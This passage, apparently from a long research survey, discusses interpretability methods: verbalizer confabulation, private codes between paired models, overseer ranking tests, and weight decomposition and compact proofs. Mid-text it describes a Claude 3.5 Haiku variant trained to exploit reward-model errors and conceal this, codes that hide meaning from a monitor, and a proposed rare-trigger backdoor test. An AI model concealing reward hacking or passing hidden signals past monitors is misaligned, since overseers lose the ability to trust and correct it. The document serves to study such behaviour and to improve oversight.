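Verbalizers' descriptions often contain made-up claims. For one text about Korean historical records, the description included a specific source that the text hadn't mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or details, and claims repeated across neighboring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes.

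Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The input text contradicted or failed to support more than 75 percent of the claims in their descriptions. One text said that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description instead gave three other names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

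Some of the unsupported claims could be correct reports of something the model had inferred, such as the user's first language, but the three invented names can't all be correct. The descriptions still contained enough information for a language model, given only a description, to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs on three open models. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more informative, but a larger share of their claims was unsupported or contradicted. In Anthropic's earlier training on its own models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. Neither result suggests that more training of this kind will reduce the rate of false claims.

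Another 2026 experiment tested how much the warm start matters. Researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's normal summaries, while for the other they asked Claude to write summaries that were related to the text but false.

| Warm start | Variance explained after warm start | Variance explained at the end | Claims true of the text at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
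| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up almost equally good at reconstruction, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Training also lowered the share of the normal NLA's claims that were true, which had been 21 percent after the warm start.

This may be partly because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly in the false summaries, even when it invented everything else. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the end of the text, still reached 0.67. A few correct words may therefore be enough to get most of the score.

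Training did remove material that didn't help reconstruction. The researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, and it disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of 780 training steps. So the warm start strongly affects how much of what the verbalizer says is true, but it doesn't determine everything the verbalizer says. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own setup for that model, so the effect could be smaller elsewhere.

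### Why false sentences can reconstruct a state

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that reconstructing a hidden state from a description tests whether the description contains enough information to identify the state, not whether it describes the state correctly. Similarly, the philosopher Keith Donnellan pointed out that someone can ask about "the man drinking a martini" and pick out the right man even when his glass contains only water.

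Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can make up for this. Let v be the verbalizer and r the reconstructor, and let s be a reversible rule for rewriting text, such as replacing "cat" with "dog" and "dog" with "cat". Now suppose that a new verbalizer applies s to everything v writes, and that a new reconstructor undoes s before reading. For every state h,

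r(s⁻¹(s(v(h)))) = r(v(h))

The score stays the same because the rule cancels out, as the matrix A did in the first section. But a person who reads the new descriptions will think that texts about cats are about dogs.

The reconstruction score can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues show this with four equally likely states: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The reconstructor's best possible average error, if its estimate must also have length 1, is

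2 − 2 × (length of the average state that fits the description)

With no description, the average of the four states is (0, 0), so the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but the average of the other two is still (0, 0) and the error is still 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for halving the possibilities. An alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state. If that copy lies about halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" becomes useful because it points to (1, 0). On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

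### Private codes

A made-up rule such as swapping "cat" and "dog" shows that a code is possible, but training might never produce one. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) looked for such codes by changing one claim in a description at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became.

The NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 for reconstruction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto counted the reconstruction as depending on a claim if changing the claim lowered this score by more than 0.05, which was true of only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims. Dingeto calls this a lower bound, because a related control succeeded only 28 percent of the time in recovering a topic that the states contained. If the claim test missed dependence equally often, the true share would be about 7.5 percent. A description can also repeat the same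 information in several places, so changing one mention may lower the score only slightly.

Hiding all the content words reduced the score to 0.04, so together they matter. But the score measures how well a description conveys the general meaning of a text, and gives little evidence about any one name or number in the description.

Dingeto found actual codes in small models trained on invented stories, for which the right answer is always known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that she was at a market "carrying a mirror", but the reconstruction score was 0.94. Replacing "mirror" with another object lowered the score by 0.11, because the word had become a signal between the two models. Codes like this appeared in all five runs with standard training.

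A separately trained reconstructor can reveal such a code because it never learned the convention. The score depended on the coded words in 53 to 89 percent of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8 to 23 percent with an independent one. With the independent one, the score still depended on true claims. Anthropic's paraphrase test could easily miss this kind of code, because a paraphrase or French translation of "carrying a mirror" still mentions a mirror.

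Denamganaï ran a similar check on two released NLAs, using a reconstructor from another family of NLAs. It showed no sign of a private code in the NLA for Qwen, but some sign of one in the NLA for Google's Gemma. The Qwen descriptions contain many false claims, so private codes can't be the main reason for such claims.

### Telling a true account from a close rival

A person overseeing a model needs to know more than the general topic of a conversation. To test whether NLA descriptions provide enough detail, Denamganaï took 96 conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma, and had a language model write a short true account of each. The model then wrote rival accounts that changed one or two details. A language model acting as the overseer read an NLA description and had to rank the true account above its rivals.

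Denamganaï scored each overseer on a scale where 0 percent meant doing no better than with a description of some other conversation and 100 percent meant a perfect ranking. The overseer scored 12 percent with the Qwen descriptions, about 25 percent with the Gemma ones, and 92 to 100 percent with the conversation itself. The descriptions helped much more with identifying which conversation an account belonged to. Several kinds of overseer scored 58 to 74 percent on that task with the Qwen descriptions.

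The verbalizer's errors may be partly due to information missing from the hidden states. Dingeto trained linear probes on the states that the Qwen NLA describes, and the probes recovered the gist of a text about three times as well as specific facts. A verbalizer can't report a detail that the state has lost, but it could omit the detail instead of inventing one.

### Whose knowledge the description contains

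A true claim may also reveal nothing beyond the input text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested for this in two older kinds of verbalizer, which answer questions about a hidden state, using questions such as which currency a country uses. On Llama 3.1 8B, a verbalizer trained for the task was right 64 percent of the time, and so was the same language model when it received only the text and the question. These questions therefore can't show that a verbalizer conveys anything beyond the text.

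The researchers then trained a target model on facts about invented people, which the verbalizer had never seen. When each person's attributes matched stereotypes about their name, the trained verbalizer named the right country 72 percent of the time. When they shuffled the attributes, its accuracy fell to 3 percent, so it had apparently been guessing from the names. When the countries and foods were also made up, the verbalizer got nothing right, although the target model had learned the facts.

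They also tried the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. The verbalizer answered correctly 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses account for some of these correct answers, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the target's hidden states could not have contained the facts.

This complicates Anthropic's most impressive result, which comes from an audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers had trained it to exploit errors in the models that score AI answers during training, and to conceal this. It had learned about the errors from documents about a fictitious Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find the root cause of its odd behavior, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with an NLA succeeded without seeing the model's training data. The researchers had not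 reliably achieved this with earlier tools, and SAEs did not reliably help.

The NLA's own training data didn't include the fictitious study either. But its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had the study's contents in its weights. A description that mentioned the study could have been a translation of the hidden state, or the state might only have triggered the verbalizer to produce what was already in its weights. The difference matters to someone who wants to know what the model was representing when it put chocolate in the recipe, but not to an auditor who wants to find the hidden behavior. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from an NLA for a later layer mentioned specific habits of the model but not their common cause.

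Another Anthropic experiment gives better evidence that the descriptions depend on the hidden state. The researchers took a direction associated with being tested and either added it to Opus 4.6's hidden states or subtracted it. Adding it made the descriptions mention testing more often, and subtracting it made them mention testing less often, even on tests where the model never wrote that it might be being tested.

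### Do models explain themselves better?

Making the verbalizer from a copy of the target might also make its explanations more accurate. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, proposed that models have "privileged access" to their own computations, meaning that a model trained to explain itself is more accurate than other models trained to explain it.

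Researchers trained several models to describe sparse autoencoder (SAE) features of Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on its whole hidden states. They used simulation scoring, which measures the correlation between the activity predicted from a description and the real activity. Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of its own states reached an average correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.21 for Qwen3-8B's descriptions. A Llama model with 70 billion weights reached only 0.13.

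Much of this difference seems to come from how well the states fit the explaining model. The larger Llama has a different hidden-state size, so it needs a linear map to read the smaller model's states. Training this map in advance to align the two sets of states raised the correlation to 0.34. On SAE features, the larger model then did about as well as the smaller one. Llama 3 8B, which is closely related to the target, reached 0.49. "Privileged access" may therefore mean little more than that the explaining model already uses the same coordinates as the target.

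Models showed similar advantages when predicting how an intervention would change an output. Qwen predicted its own result exactly in 64 percent of cases, and Llama predicted Qwen's in 54 percent. But Qwen was still exactly right in 60 percent of cases without seeing the patched hidden state, so most of its success came from the prompt and its general knowledge. Qwen was also better than Llama at predicting how removing a hint from a question would affect Llama's output.

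### Does the model use what the description mentions?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing descriptions. They had Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference to the model's real hidden state:

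h′ = h + α‖h‖ × d / ‖d‖, with d = r(edited z) − r(original z)

Here α sets the length of the added vector relative to the state. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and often wrote "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The added vector had to be at least half as long as the state itself before "rabbit" disappeared completely. When the researchers instead replaced the whole state with the reconstruction from the edited description, the rhyme did not change. The same replacement did work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. In Opus 4.6, the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer. But if the result were a subspace illusion, we would also expect adding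 a vector to work where replacing the whole state fails.

The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting vector at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than with a random vector. Since the edit contained no number, the vector probably changed how the model represented the reward. The behavior itself was fragile, however, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

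These experiments show that some descriptions mention things the model uses, but not that descriptions mention everything important. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then ran the models again without it to find out whether the hint had caused each answer. A linear probe could read the hint's effect from the hidden state, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. An overseer who trusted the descriptions would have missed the cause of the answer.

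### Making states easier to describe

Dingeto tried two ways of training NLAs to make claims that the reconstruction depends on. Both raised the training score, but neither improved results on the separate test of individual claims. Dingeto then changed the target model, using a method called RECAP. During training, small linear readouts had to recover chosen facts from the model's hidden states, so the model learned to keep those facts readable. RECAP resembles a concept bottleneck, except that the model can also use information other than the chosen facts.

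In the small story models, new verbalizers then stated nearly all the chosen facts correctly, and no private codes appeared. The models' prediction error hardly changed. On Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, the improvement was partial. Words that the verbalizer reported in the text were actually there 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for an ordinary version of the model.

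A probe was more reliable than the sentences. It scored a random true claim above a random false one 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without the special training. Dingeto also simulated an attacker who inserted false words chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. The probe still scored the true words higher 95 percent of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than guessing. An overseer could let the verbalizer propose claims and use probes to check them.

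This method works only for facts that the developer chose in advance. For other words, the probe did no better than it did on the ordinary model. The facts also went back to being hard to read within a few hundred steps of further training without the readouts. Nobody has tried the method on a large model. The method also doesn't make the model use the facts, since replacing the hidden states that held them barely affected the model's behavior.

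Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, reduced false descriptions by changing the verbalizer's task. In their system, AVPO, the verbalizer tries to reconstruct the original text from a hidden state. A separate model then answers questions using only the reconstructed text, so people can see where each answer came from. They trained the verbalizer to produce reconstructions that preserve the original text's meaning, names and numbers.

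On summaries of patients' medical records, three verbalizers trained to answer questions invented a patient's name 87 to 99 percent of the time, while AVPO did so 10 percent of the time. But AVPO named the right patient only 3 percent of the time, so it mostly avoided false names by leaving names out. It got the patient's sex right 70 percent of the time, the same as a model that guessed without seeing any text. It was better at general meaning, and identified the intent of harmful requests more often than the other verbalizers.

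Leaving out a name is better than inventing one. But AVPO learns to reproduce the text, so its output can't be expected to reveal that a model represents an English-speaking user as Russian, or that a hint changed the model's answer.

### How to recognize a translator

To tell a translator from a simulator, researchers could train two copies of a model on different facts about invented people, so that one learns that Mia lives in Oslo and the other that she lives in Lima. Both copies would then read the same sentence about Mia, and a probe would confirm that each hidden state contains the city that copy learned. The verbalizer would come from a third copy that had learned neither fact.

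A verbalizer that infers everything from the text would describe both states the same way. One that used the state as a random seed might name different cities, but would match them to the right copies only half the time. Success on hundreds of such pairs, with cities that the names don't suggest, would be good evidence of translation. An independent reconstructor should also be able to use the descriptions to tell the two states apart, which would rule out a private code.

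To test whether the model uses the information in a description, the researchers could change "Oslo" to "Lima" in the description, add the resulting difference to the hidden state, and ask which language Mia's neighbors speak. The answer should change from Norwegian to Spanish, but no more often than it does when they copy the whole state from the other model.

These tests don't show how the verbalizer behaves when people are wrong about the world, as in the vault. To find out, researchers could train it only on cases that people judge correctly, then test it on deceptions that the researchers set up. They would know that the diamond was gone, while people watching the camera would say it was still there. If the verbalizer kept reporting the theft across kinds of deception that were absent from its training, it would be doing what a human simulator can't.

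## Can weights be explained, and the explanation proved?

A verbalizer can describe a hidden state only after some input has produced it. If a model misbehaves only on a rare prompt, an auditor who never tries that prompt will never see the hidden state that reveals the problem. An explanation of the weights could cover untested prompts, because the weights determine how the model would respond to them.

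Researchers look for patterns in whole matrices rather than in single weights, because changes to neighboring weights can cancel out, as they did with the matrix A in the first section. They have done this most thoroughly for a small network that adds numbers.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Sums start again from 0 when they reach 113, much as hours start again after 12, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and learned to add nearly all the rest correctly.

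An ordinary clock shows how the method works. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes an angle of 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It then combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

The cosine and sine of 270° are 0 and −1, and those of 150° are about −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give 0.5 for the cosine of the sum and about 0.87 for its sine. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the hour hand's angle at 2 o'clock, five hours after 9.

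The last step gives each possible answer c the score cos(a + b − c), which is 1 for the right answer. With 113 numbers on one circle, the answer next to the right one would score 0.998, which is almost the same. The network avoids this by using five circles. Adding 1 moves the point 14/113 of a full turn on one circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer next to it scores about −2.

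This pattern is visible in the weights. The matrix that converts neuron activity into answer scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each circle. Along one of them, the neurons' activity was 44.6 cos a cos b − 43.6 sin a sin b plus small terms, which is close to a multiple of the first identity. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the predictions became much worse. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70 percent. When they kept only the neuron activity outside the ten directions, the network did worse than guessing.

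The network first memorized its training examples, and its accuracy on other pairs stayed low for thousands of rounds of training. Using the explanation, the researchers tracked the five frequencies and could see the general method developing well before that accuracy rose.

It remained unexplained how the networks carry out the multiplication that the identities require, since these neurons only add their inputs and replace negative results with zero. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this step for networks that use a variant called the "pizza" algorithm. These networks average the two points and then double the angle. For instance, points at 90° and 30° average to a point at 60°, and doubling gives 120°. To do the doubling, each neuron in effect computes the area of one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate an integral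 whose exact value is proportional to cos(a + b − c). In the main network studied, the approximation was off by only 3 to 5 percent.

Averaging fails for two opposite points because their average is the center of the circle, which has no angle. Yip and colleagues found that the network compensates with weaker waves at twice the frequency. So researchers can use an explanation of weights to identify inputs that are likely to cause problems before testing any.

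### Trigonometry in language models

Language models seem to do something similar. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights as they added numbers below 100. The hidden states for the numbers lay close to a helix, which combines a line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. This fits loosely with Haiku's two paths, since the line tracks size and the circle of 10 tracks the last digit.

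To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J, one of the three models, a sum and replaced the hidden state for the sum's first number with the helix's version of a different number. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the answer to the new sum by 7.21. Copying in the different number's real state raised it by 8.34, and using a standard statistical summary that, like the helix, has nine numbers raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work.

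In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 appear to build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't determine how the MLPs build it, and they offer the trigonometric identities only as a hypothesis. They have therefore explained the hidden states much better than the weights. They also cite a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, who studied the same three models. That account concluded that particular neurons apply many separate rules of thumb, rather than the model following a single algorithm.

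Hardly anyone adds by trigonometry, but anyone who remembers the identities can follow the method because its concepts are familiar. This is encouraging for realists, though less so because researchers chose a task that mathematicians had already described completely, and nobody has a comparable description of how to recognize sarcasm.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Researchers have to find the parts of most language model computations without knowing the algorithm in advance. Training a model so that most of its weights are zero makes this easier, but doesn't explain the dense models that people already use. Parameter decomposition splits a trained model's weights into components, so that the model needs only a few of them to process each input.

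For example, the matrix [[2, 0], [0, 3]] is the sum of [[2, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 3]]. The first part alone turns the state (1, 0) into (2, 0), as the whole matrix does. For the state (0, 1), the second part alone is enough. The matrices in real networks don't split this neatly, so the parts have to be learned.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered. Each component was as large as the whole model, so the method was practical only for small networks. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from later that year, used much smaller components, each of which read one direction in the hidden state and wrote to another. It tested whether a component mattered by removing random combinations of components. Researchers got as far as applying it to a single layer of GPT-2 Small.

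Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a whole language model, though one with only four layers and 67 million weights. Their method minimizes a sum of five terms:

β₁ × (damage from the worst removals found) + β₂ × (damage from random removals) + β₃ × (total importance) + β₄ × (frequency of use) + β₅ × (weights left over)

The researchers choose the values of the β's. A separate network estimates an importance g, between 0 and 1, for each piece at each token. Training multiplies each piece by some number between g and 1 and penalizes any resulting change in the model's predictions. A piece with g = 1 therefore stays unchanged, while one with g = 0 can be partly or completely removed. The third term pushes the importance estimates down, the fourth favors pieces that the model rarely uses, and the fifth keeps the sum of the pieces close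 to the original weights.

The model has to tolerate the removal of any combination of unimportant pieces, including all of them at once. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so an explanation could leave both out and still predict the output. Removing only one changes the score by 5, so under the stricter rule both count as important. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the 2026 method adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging ones.

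This rule also discourages splitting one mechanism into many near-copies, because switching the copies back on would repeat its effect. When the researchers made room for eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Dictionaries like the one behind Haiku's replacement model, by contrast, grew roughly in proportion to the room available.

### How well the pieces hold up

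The main decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 active on each token. The original model's prediction error was 2.71. With only the important pieces, it rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for importance. This increase is larger than it sounds, because the original model had reached 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training.

The adversary did far more damage. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the altered model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 in KL divergence, a standard measure, and after 160 steps they differed by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues reasonably argue that a faithful decomposition needn't survive every possible attack, but this leaves open how much robustness is enough.

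One of their case studies shows how much a simple test can miss. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. The researchers found 14 pieces that predict the bracket correctly with everything else switched off. But the prediction failed completely once the adversary could switch other pieces back on. A search that included the adversary found 162 pieces behind the same prediction one variable earlier, after "u". People can probably follow 14 pieces, but 162 is a lot to follow for one prediction.

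They also used the decomposition to edit the model by hand. They chose a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons and changed the direction it writes, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, so fine-tuning is still the more practical choice for this job.

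The pieces are fixed, but their importance depends on the input. To find out when a piece matters, researchers still look at texts on which it is important, much as they do with SAE features. The decomposition therefore doesn't yet explain what the model would do with a kind of text nobody has looked at.

### From explanation to proof

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can run all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs, which proves a network's exact accuracy. This kind of proof requires no understanding of the network, and it becomes impossible when there are too many inputs.

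The networks give about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number just below it, then copy whatever they attend to. The researchers used this explanation to write programs that calculate a lower bound on the networks' accuracy. They proved that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are, so a mistaken explanation can only make the bound too low.

One program checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input (5, 9, 40, 12), it checks sequences such as (5, 5, 40, 12) and (9, 9, 40, 12). If the network gets all these sequences right, it must also get the original input right. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

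| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention grows with a number's size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, but ignore which parts barely vary | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than 5 percentage points lower. The last two rows show more directly that understanding the network helps. Their proofs take about the same amount of computation, but knowing that some parts of the network barely vary doubles the accuracy the researchers can prove.

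Ayonrinde and Jaburi see compact proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to test competing explanations of networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier papers had explained these networks in two different ways. When Wu and colleagues turned one of those explanations into a proof, it guaranteed no accuracy above 0 percent for any of the 100 networks they trained. A proof based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input.

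For roughly half the networks, their own bound was also 0 percent. They looked more closely and found that many of these networks did not fit their explanation, so the failed proofs had exposed real gaps. Interventions were less informative, because tests that seemed to support the earlier explanation gave similar results on a network where that explanation could not apply.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed proof doesn't refute an explanation, because the researchers may have turned the explanation into a proof inefficiently. More than one explanation could also lead to a successful proof, with one giving a shorter proof and another a tighter bound.

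### Why noise defeats the proofs

Every explanation leaves out small effects that look like noise. Suppose it leaves out 100 effects, each of which raises or lowers a score by 0.1. If they are independent, they usually add up to about 1, because most of them cancel. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost never make a mistake. But a proof has to allow for all 100 changing the score in the same direction, for a total of 10, so it can't guarantee the right answer.

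Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bounds the error layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

where K is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two states. If K is 2 and each layer adds 0.1, the bound after ten layers is 102.3, even if the real error hardly grows. A better bound needs a reason why the errors don't build up. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short reason that people could understand. They suggest that researchers might settle for arguments about typical errors instead of the worst case, which would mean giving up the guarantee.

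Even in the simple pizza networks, the proved limit on the relative error was 48 to 70 percent, while the actual error was 3 to 5 percent. Researchers also used to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one dictionary for many layers. For a language model with 33 million weights, this method gave an informative result for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

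Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a narrower result about larger models, a limit on how far an SAE's reconstruction can be from the real hidden state when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. They construct a region of hidden states that covers these replacements and bound the error anywhere in it. Training an SAE for GPT-2 with this test in mind lowered the limit by about 90 percent. Even so, only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. The SAE may not be the cause, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own next-word prediction 21 percent of the time. The method checks one layer at a time, because current verifiers can't handle the full model.

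### Is a proof an explanation?

The proofs by Gross and colleagues have two parts. One is a mathematical argument that the program never overstates the accuracy. The other is the record of the program's run, which has about two million operations even for the shortest proofs in the table. A person who needs a guarantee can understand the argument and leave the record to a computer. The idea behind the program, that larger numbers get more attention, explains more about how the network works.

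People found that idea first and wrote the proofs afterwards. Gross and colleagues say that the proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights. If computers searched for short proofs, the proofs they found might rely on regularities that nobody can name. Such a proof would show that the network contains something worth understanding, as student networks did for AlphaZero's chess concepts, but wouldn't explain it to anyone.

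A proof also needs an exact statement of what the network should do. "Output the largest number" is exact, but nobody has written an equally exact definition of an honest answer. For language models, researchers would probably have to start with narrower claims, such as that a given part of the weights never affects the output on a specified set of inputs.

### Tests for larger models

The most direct test would use behavior that nobody can find by sampling ordinary prompts. One team would train a language model to misbehave in response to a rare trigger. A second team would get the weights and a parameter decomposition, but no example of the trigger, and would have to write down what the trigger is before running the model on it. Other teams would search for it with prompts alone or with an SAE. If the team with the decomposition succeeded more often than the others over many such models,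 that would show that explanations of weights can cover untested cases.

Researchers should repeat this on models with one billion, ten billion and a hundred billion weights, using an equally thorough adversary, and record how many pieces each explanation requires. If closing a bracket takes 162 pieces in a tiny model and many thousands in a large one, people will need a way to group the pieces before they can understand the result.

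The next milestone for proofs would be a useful bound on the error for a complete language model with several layers, on a task with too many inputs to run them all. Researchers could then add layers and compare the bound with the largest error they can find by searching. If the bound kept growing much faster than that error, they would have to find out why the real errors cancel or accept something weaker than a proof.
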